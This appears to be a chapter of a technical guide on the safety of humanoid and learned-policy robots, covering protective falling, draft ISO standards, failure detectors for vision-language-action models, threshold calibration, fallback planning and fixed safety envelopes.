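In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the second model reduced the average peak contact force by 68 per cent compared with a robot that kept trying to walk, from 4,036 N to 1,279 N. Damping the joints alone gave 3,138 N, so the second model's force was 59 per cent lower than with that method. The share of falls in which the head or hands hit something dropped from 99 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

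On the real robot, the measured peak impulse, which combines force with how long it acts, was 22 per cent lower than with damping. That is close to the 18 per cent reduction in simulated impulse, but it does not confirm the much larger reduction in simulated force.

Meng and colleagues trained their model to protect the robot when it falls. In training, a blow to the head or hands counted 2,000 times as much as the same blow to the torso or elbows, so the robot learned to land on its sturdiest parts. If a child were underneath, those parts would hit the child. The model receives no information about people nearby, so it cannot steer the fall away from them. It also works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, not on stairs.

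*Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a similar limitation. Its model learned to reduce damage by forming a triangle with the robot's body, but the paper leaves awareness of nearby objects to future work. IEEE Spectrum's *Airbags could protect humanoid robots from catastrophic falls* discusses another option, but airbags too would have to inflate in the short time between detection and impact.

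When Meng and colleagues changed the robot's walking style, the falling model still worked, but they had to retrain the predictor. Developers should therefore reopen the safety case's record for fall prediction whenever they update the walking software. They should also record that the predictor and the walking software both rely on the tilt sensor, since a fault in that sensor could both cause a fall and prevent the predictor from detecting it.

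### Why balance does not fit a failure rate

Performance level d works well for a simple safety function, such as a relay that cuts power, because engineers can estimate how often each part fails and add the rates. Prather and Keller argue that this calculation is not enough for balance, because a robot can slip on a wet floor even when every part is working. They recommend analysing such weaknesses the way ISO 21448 does for cars.

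The same target would be very hard to meet for falls. A robot that takes 3,000 steps an hour could fall only once in three billion steps to achieve one fall per million hours. By the rule of three, developers would need three million hours without a fall to support that rate with 95 per cent confidence. A thousand robots each working 3,000 hours a year would take a year to accumulate those hours, provided the software and floors stayed the same.

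Prather and Keller propose standard tests instead, in which examiners push a standing robot, load it with weights or make it fall, and measure the result. They found no published test methods specifically for humanoids. They concede that good test results may not carry over to real work, where a robot often does several things at once. Such tests could show that a robot falls in the intended direction after a push, but the safety case would still need evidence about how often it falls.

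### Standards still in draft

Three ISO standards leave a gap, according to a proposal on BSI's website. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply in factories.

ISO 25785-1 should fill that gap. The draft covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, however many legs or wheels they have. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or limit public access. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular jobs.

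The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, so it would not cover a humanoid that a person steers remotely, even though that robot would fall just as hard. It also excludes loads such as molten metal and acid, so a factory that wants a humanoid to carry them will need a separate safety argument.

A committee was still reviewing the draft in mid-2026. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarises a guide for Robot Magazine, reported that ISO had announced no publication date. In January, European standards bodies started a project to adopt the same text, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

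The revision of ISO 13482 is further along. By mid-2026 it had reached the final draft, and Le Fil Robotique described it in September as awaiting approval. ISO says the new edition will cover service robots in personal and commercial use, including the conditions for physical contact with people, but not medical robots. The current edition, from 2014, directs designers to minimise instability and refers them to wheelchair stability tests. Prather and Keller point out that those tests do not address a robot that balances itself or changes its footing.

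A buyer needs to know which standard applies, because the same humanoid could come under ISO 25785-1 in a factory and ISO 13482 in a hotel. Safety evidence for the factory may not be enough for the hotel, where guests have no training and children may run up to the robot.

Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan to write those standards by 2028. China already has more than 400 humanoid models. A government programme aims to have humanoids in regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026, with capacity to deploy them on the scale of 10,000 units, so many could be at work before the standards exist.

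### What a manufacturer has said

At a trade show in 2025, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility Robotics, said of the industry, "We are silent with regards to safety" (quoted in Tech Briefs, 2025). She complained that it lacked even a basic emergency stop button. She also said that no humanoid was yet "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people without touching the same objects.

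Wise said that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, whereas a humanoid is useful because it can touch and handle things. She listed safety responses and human detection among seven problems the industry had to solve. Tech Briefs does not report what Agility's humanoid, Digit, does when it loses its balance. At the show, Digit moved boxes inside a confined area, so visitors' safety did not depend on its balance.

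The American delegation working on ISO 25785-1 included an Agility employee, as project leader, and a representative of Boston Dynamics. Le Fil Robotique reports that Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has urged American policymakers to prefer voluntary, industry-led standards to binding regulation. The committee needs manufacturers because they know more than anyone about how their robots fall. But manufacturers also have a commercial interest in a standard that lets humanoids work outside fenced areas, so a factory manager should ask to see the fallback record before removing the fence.

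## Robots whose whole behaviour is learned

The delivery robot's kerb detector is learned, but the rest of its software follows written rules. Some newer robots instead run on a learned policy, a trained model that turns sensor input directly into actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that also takes instructions in ordinary language, such as "put the lid on the pot". *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) explains that a VLA combines vision, language and action in one neural network. End-to-end driving models similarly turn camera images into a car's path or its steering and braking.

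*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes how a vision-language-action model (VLA) called π0 controls a robot arm. The model predicts the next 50 movements, each as seven numbers that cover the gripper's position, its angle and whether it is open. The arm makes the first five movements, and then the model predicts another 50 from new camera images.

### What a learned policy does to the record

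In an older design, one program lists nearby objects and another uses the list to plan a path. Engineers can attach a trigger to either result. The delivery robot's monitor, for example, compares the kerb reading with the map. A learned policy may output wheel commands without producing a kerb reading. Its intermediate results are long lists of unlabelled numbers, and one recent failure detector reads 6,144 of them at every step. These numbers may encode the kerb's position, but the developers would have to find it and show that they could rely on it.

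Open-ended instructions add another difficulty, which is the number of possible tasks. A robot that can do ten things with 20 objects in 20 places has 4,000 possible tasks, not counting different wordings of the same request. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting failures, reports that VLAs succeed up to 80 to 90 per cent of the time on familiar tasks but only 30 to 60 per cent on new ones.

The side effects of retraining also spread from the kerb detector's answers to all the robot's movements, so new demonstrations of opening drawers could change how a robot carries a pan. These differences affect each part of the record:

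| Difference | Operational design domain (ODD) | List of unhandled conditions | Old evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No object list or plan | A separate sensor or program has to detect the boundary. | Developers can record what the robot did wrong, but often not which step failed. | Tests of a separate detector or planner no longer apply. |
| Open-ended instructions | It has to limit requests as well as places and weather. | It can only give examples, because nobody can list every request. | Success with one wording is weak evidence about another. |
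| Retraining | A condition that the old model handled may now be outside it. | Closed entries may need to reopen. | Results belong to the old version, but developers can repeat the tests. |

### Looking for signs of failure

There is no kerb reading to check, so researchers look for signs of failure in the policy's internal numbers, the robot's movements or the camera images. A failure detector turns these signs into a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

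The detector in *SAFE* is a small neural network that takes numbers from the policy's last layer as input. It is trained on successful and failed runs, and adds less than a millisecond to each step. *SAFE* tests it on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, such as pressing a button and unfolding a cloth, using 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. Three of the tasks were kept out of training. On those three, the detector gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one in at most 64 per cent of random pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best average in simulation was 78 per cent.

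*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs and raises an alarm when the current situation looks too different from them. Developers therefore don't have to collect examples of every kind of failure. The researchers tested it on policies that had each learned a single task from human demonstrations. The best scoring methods averaged about 76 per cent balanced accuracy in simulation and about 74 per cent on two real robot arms that folded towels and cleaned up spills. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

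### Where to set the threshold

Both detectors set their thresholds with conformal prediction, which uses the scores from earlier successful runs. In a simple version, developers record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, they calculate:

position of the threshold = (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95

The threshold is therefore the 95th smallest score. If conditions stay the same, the next successful run's score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the order. It causes a false alarm only if it falls in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent. The two detectors use a more elaborate version, in which the threshold changes during the run.

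The 5 per cent false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the developers might have collected. By chance, about one set in 20 would give a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 9 per cent.

This calculation does not limit how many failures the detector misses, because it uses no failed runs. A detector that produced random numbers would meet the 5 per cent limit and miss 95 per cent of failures. To limit misses, developers could apply the same method to 99 failed runs, taking the highest score from each run and setting the threshold at the fifth lowest of these. The detector would then miss at most 5 per cent of similar failures, on average. But if this threshold is lower than the one from the successful runs, no single threshold can meet both limits.

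*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) acknowledges that its monitor, Sentinel, would need data from failed runs to guarantee detection. Sentinel looks for erratic movements and a lack of progress, and the paper warns that robots may fail in other ways. A detector could therefore miss an unknown unknown even if its developers have collected data from many failures.

Conformal prediction also loses its guarantee when conditions change. Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel before the folding task and put a blue spatula beside it. They used a green towel for the spill task, although the training data contained only white and grey ones. With thresholds set under the original conditions, most detection methods did worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Many of those successful runs were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. *SAFE*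 also exceeded its false-alarm limit on three of five benchmarks when the tasks were new.

These studies count a run as successful if the robot completed the task. If a robot carried a hot pan over a toddler's head and put it on the stove, the run would count as a success, and the detector would learn to treat it as normal. Developers who want to use such a detector in a safety case should also label which runs were dangerous.

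### The detectors of 2026

Calibrating a detector on some changed conditions is one way to prepare for them. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the data for a SAFE-style detector. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught. On a real arm controlled by π0, the average score over a range of thresholds rose from 0.41 to 0.54. However, a detector that raised the alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. With a second VLA, the new method scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for constant alarms.

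Developers also have to decide which part of a failed run counts as failure. Ma and colleagues point out that the SAFE detector's training labels count the whole run, including the early part when the robot is still working normally, so the detector can raise its alarm too early or too late. They therefore mark the moment each failure begins, and reduce the work by asking people to label only the runs the detector is most uncertain about.

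*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, which is designed to limit both false alarms and failures it does not catch in time. It uses only the part of a failed run before the failure becomes apparent. Its calibration either finds a threshold that should meet both limits, with 90 per cent confidence, or reports that it cannot.

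The researchers ran this calibration 14 times on simulated tasks, varying which tasks were held back or how the data were shuffled. Depending on the limits they chose, it found no acceptable threshold in four to seven of the 14 runs. In the remaining runs, both limits held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 per cent of those runs, and the limit on late or missed detection held in 57 to 90 per cent. Failing to find a threshold is useful for a safety case, because it shows developers before deployment that they cannot support the claim.

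The results on a real robot arm were weaker. On tasks new to the detector, VLA-TuG scored 25.8 out of 100 for early detection, while random alarms would score at most about 20. Gemini, an AI model, marked the start of each failure from the videos, so mistakes in its labels could affect these figures.

Podolinsky and colleagues also calculate how likely an alarm is to be real. In their tests, the lower limit was 58 to 71 per cent. As with the delivery robot's novelty detector, the answer depends on how rare the problem is:

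share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × a)

Here p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures caught and a is the share of successes that cause a false alarm. If half of all runs fail, 89 per cent of the alarms from a detector with d = 0.8 and a = 0.1 are correct. If one run in 100 fails, only 7.5 per cent of the same detector's alarms are correct. As a robot improves, its operators will therefore find that a smaller share of alarms are real.

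#### How early the alarm comes

In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how much of the task remains. They fit a linear formula to the internal numbers of π0.5, a successor to π0, using only successful runs. Their monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the average successful run, so a robot that works slowly but correctly could cause a false alarm.

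They compared several detectors on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, and set each one to raise false alarms on 5 per cent of successes. The share of failures caught by each point in the run was:

| Detector | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| *SAFE*, without memory of earlier steps | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
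| *SAFE*, with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, a large video model with extra training | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

None of the detectors caught more than 37 per cent of failures by halfway through the task, and all of them missed at least 23 per cent by the end. If a robot picks up a hot pan in the first quarter of a task, nearly all the alarms will come while it is holding the pan or after dropping it.

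In tests of six tasks on a real robot arm, the progress probe scored 0.92 for moving a bag of sweets but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. Guessing would score 0.5. A few spilled beans take up very little of the camera image. When the researchers left the coffee bean task out of the probe's training, its score on that task rose to 0.84. They had only 20 runs per task, so chance could explain much of this change.

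In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to gain time by judging a movement before the robot makes it. One part of their monitor estimates the current risk from the camera images. The other predicts how the policy's proposed movements will change the scene and estimates the risk afterwards. To check that this second part uses the proposed movements, they swapped in movements from another run of the same task. Its balanced accuracy in simulation fell from 76 to 67 per cent.

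The complete monitor averaged 80 per cent balanced accuracy on a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. But the researchers only recorded the alarms and let the robot carry on, so the test measured how well the monitor recognised failures, not whether responding to its alarms would have prevented harm.

### A fallback that still works after the alarm

An alarm helps only if the robot still has a safe response when it sounds, one that does not rely on the model that may have failed. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) builds this requirement into the planning of normal movements. Its example is a delivery drone that uses a neural network to navigate a city. If the network becomes unreliable, the drone should land, but not on a busy road.

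The developers define a recovery set, meaning situations in which the robot can stay safe without the network. For the drone, these are landings away from the road. At every step, the planner then does the following:

- It plans a normal route and a fallback route that uses only measurements the drone can still trust.
- It checks that the fallback ends in the recovery set despite wind and ordinary errors in the drone's estimated position.
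- It gives both routes the same first movement, so the drone can still switch to the rest of the fallback if the network fails during that movement.

In the simulation, the drone slowed before the road and crossed only when it had a fallback that ended on the far side. A simpler planner looked for a fallback only after the network had failed, and its drone came down in the road. These simulations assumed a monitor that detected every failure immediately.

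Sinha and colleagues also show how to calibrate an imperfect monitor with recorded failures of the network. The chance of missing a failure is at most:

δ + 1 / (n + 1) + D

The developers choose δ, and n is the number of recorded failures. D measures how much the conditions at the time of failure differ from those in the recordings. With δ at 5 per cent and 99 failures, the limit is 6 per cent plus D. If the conditions are the same, D is zero. In a new city it could be large, and the developers have no general way to calculate it.

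The method is harder to apply to a VLA, because there may be no long-term plan to compare with the fallback. A separate program could instead check each short series of movements and block it if the fallback would no longer work afterwards. For a robot arm, that program would need a way to locate people and objects without relying on the VLA.

Later studies have tested parts of this idea on other machines. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026), a humanoid doing a side flip can continue, return to standing or fall in a way that protects its head. In simulations with moderately changed physical conditions, the robot managed to return to standing in 89 per cent of the situations where it tried. The protective fall avoided a blow to the head in nearly all of those situations, so the robot still had a fallback when it could no longer land upright.

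On the real robot, the predictor classified all 13 flips correctly and gave an average warning of 0.54 s before the five failures. With only five failures, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar average warning of 0.58 s before the torso hits the ground. Its monitor switches to a balancing policy when it predicts that the robot cannot recover or when its prediction is too uncertain.

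A fallback can itself be a learned policy, but a more complex response is not always better. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tested a learned correction for π0.5 in simulation, and it did no better than moving the arm back. The comparison is based mainly on one task. According to the paper, a badly timed retreat on a real robot could cause a collision, for instance if someone is leaning over the arm.

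### Hot pans and people who need support

In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a robot first tries a braking manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance for every state in which the robot may operate. If that fails, it backs up, then looks for a new plan and finally asks a human for help. The guarantee depends on braking always being available and safe, which may not be true of a robot carrying something dangerous.

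The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that cutting a robot's power can make it drop its load. A pan of hot oil dropped from 90 cm hits the floor in about 0.4 s. Holding the pan still in the air is better, but somebody could walk into it, and the motors need power to hold it up. The best fallback is usually to put the pan down.

The robot should therefore choose a clear, heatproof surface and store a path to it before lifting the pan. A simple controller could follow that path using the arm's joint sensors, without the VLA. If somebody then puts a chopping board on the chosen spot, the robot can no longer use this fallback, even though it is working normally. A separate sensor has to detect the obstruction, and the robot should find another spot or put the pan down while it still can.

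*Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) proposes that household robots consider how likely a failure is to affect nearby people, pets and objects, and how badly. A robot could then choose a safer route, such as carrying the pan along the worktop instead of across the kitchen where the dog is asleep.

A robot that is helping someone stand up cannot safely let go, and holding its arm rigid could hurt them if their knees gave way. It could lower them slowly onto a chair instead of holding them up until someone else takes over. This needs working motors, force sensors and a chair in the right place. Calling for help is not enough if a carer takes 30 seconds to arrive and the person can stand for only 10. *Physical AI* concludes that a robot needs a safe way to wait if human help could come too late. If the developers cannot provide one, they should exclude the task from the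 ODD.

### The delivery robot after a software replacement

Suppose the delivery robot's developers replace its kerb detector and driving software with one learned policy. It turns camera and depth images into wheel commands. The sensors, brakes, separate monitor and simple backup controller stay the same. The developers then have to go through the records for the flooded kerb and the fallback:

| Record | Entry | Status | Reason |
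|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded kerb | Standing water can hide the kerb from the camera and depth sensor. | Survives | The robot has the same sensors. |
| Flooded kerb | The robot could roll into traffic. | Survives | The road and the robot's speed are the same. |
| Flooded kerb | Dispatchers stop crossings in heavy rain and for 12 hours afterwards. | Survives | The rule does not depend on the robot's software. |
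| Flooded kerb | The robot locates a flooded kerb in time. | Can no longer be stated | The policy does not report a kerb position. |
| Flooded kerb | The robot must locate both kerbs before it sets off. | Can no longer be stated | The same. |
| Flooded kerb | Hose test. | Needs new evidence | The test now has to measure where the wheels stop. |
| Fallback | The robot stops if a sensor fails on the pavement. | Survives | The separate monitor still checks the sensor data. |
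| Fallback | The robot stops if it finds no kerb where the map places one. | Can no longer be stated | There is no kerb reading to compare with the map. |
| Fallback | The brakes need 0.4 s. | Survives | The brakes are the same, provided the new computer is not much heavier. |
| Fallback | The robot finishes a crossing along a stored line. | Needs new evidence | The line used to depend on the kerbs it had located. |
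| Fallback | A remote operator confirms that the cause of a stop is gone. | Needs new evidence | A high failure score does not identify the cause. |

The developers could restore the missing entries by keeping the old kerb detector as a separate monitor. The policy would drive the robot, and the old detector would stop it if the kerb reading did not match the map. But the old test results apply only if the robot still approaches kerbs in much the same way. If it approaches faster or at a sharper angle under the new policy, the detector may register the kerb too late.

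VLA-TuG might help the remote operator, because it also predicts the type of failure from a list of ten, such as a failed grasp. In the researchers' tests, it did better than always naming the most common types but was often wrong, so the operator would have to treat its prediction as a suggestion. A delivery robot would need its own list.

#### What to repeat after retraining

The developers can reuse their test plan for each new version of the policy, but they need new results. To support the limit of one late stop in 300, they have to repeat the 900 approaches, which takes 30 hours at two minutes each.

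Retraining the robot's model can change the internal numbers that the failure detector uses, so the detector also needs checking. *SAFE* had to train separate detectors for two versions of the same model that had learned to control different robots. Retraining the detector is quick (VLA-TuG takes 6.8 s on one graphics card), but the developers first have to collect new runs. If the delivery robot fails once in 300 approaches, they would need almost 30,000 approaches to collect 99 failures. They could stage failures on a test track instead, but those may not resemble the ones on real streets.

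The detector in *ReAP* that estimates the current risk may be easier to keep when the policy changes, because it uses camera images rather than the policy's internal numbers. It still learns from the policy's own runs, so developers should not assume it will recognise a new version's mistakes. The fallback record should list the policy and detector versions together, and any change to the policy should prompt a review of both.

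### A simple envelope around the policy

Developers can also put fixed limits around the policy instead of trying to explain it. A simple program enforces limits on position, speed and force, and overrides any command that would break them. Engineers can verify this program thoroughly, as in the Simplex architecture of the 1990s. If no command from the policy can cause serious harm, developers can tolerate gaps in their knowledge of the policy.

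For the delivery robot, an envelope could prevent the wheels from rolling off the pavement except at an approved crossing. Suppose the robot's estimated position can be wrong by 30 cm, the program needs 0.2 s to react and the brakes need 30 cm to stop the robot from full speed. If the robot is heading straight for the kerb at 1.5 m/s, braking has to start at this distance from the edge on the map:

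distance = 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9 m

At 0.5 m/s, the distance shrinks to about 43 cm. The same calculation works for any policy, whatever its training data. It also works at a flooded kerb, because the program uses the map and does not have to detect the edge. This is a strong argument for an envelope, since the evidence about the most serious hazard would remain valid after retraining or any other software update.

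The position estimate has to be right, however. If the robot gets its position from the same camera the policy uses, misleading images could make both fail together. The program also has to determine when the robot may enter the road, where braking may no longer be safe. At that point the robot needs a clear route to the far pavement and a controller that can follow it without the policy.

A tight envelope may cause so many stops that the robot is of little use. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* therefore recommends reporting both the collision rate and how often the robot uses each fallback. A developer who reports only collisions could make a poor policy look safe by stopping the robot constantly.

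Limits that a model learns in training are weaker evidence than an external envelope. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes SafeVLA, whose training gives dangerous behaviour a penalty score and aims to keep the total below a set level. This may make accidents less common, but nothing outside the model blocks a dangerous command, and the developers have to test the behaviour again after retraining.

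Published work on safety cases can help developers structure this argument. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) draws on a driving system called SimLingo to present reusable outlines of claims. Developers still have to supply the evidence for their own vehicle and its routes. Even the complete safety case for SMIRK, the emergency-braking system, covers only pedestrian detection. A household robot that accepts almost any request needs a much broader argument.

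An envelope covers less of the danger as a robot's range of tasks grows. Most of the serious harm a delivery robot could do involves being in the wrong place or moving too fast, and a simple program can check both. But a household robot asked to "give Grandma her tablets" can stay within every limit on position, speed and force and still hand her the wrong ones. The developers could add another simple check outside the model by requiring the robot to scan the packet's barcode and compare it with her prescription. They would need a similar check for every dangerous kind of request, or have the robot refuse the requests they cannot check.
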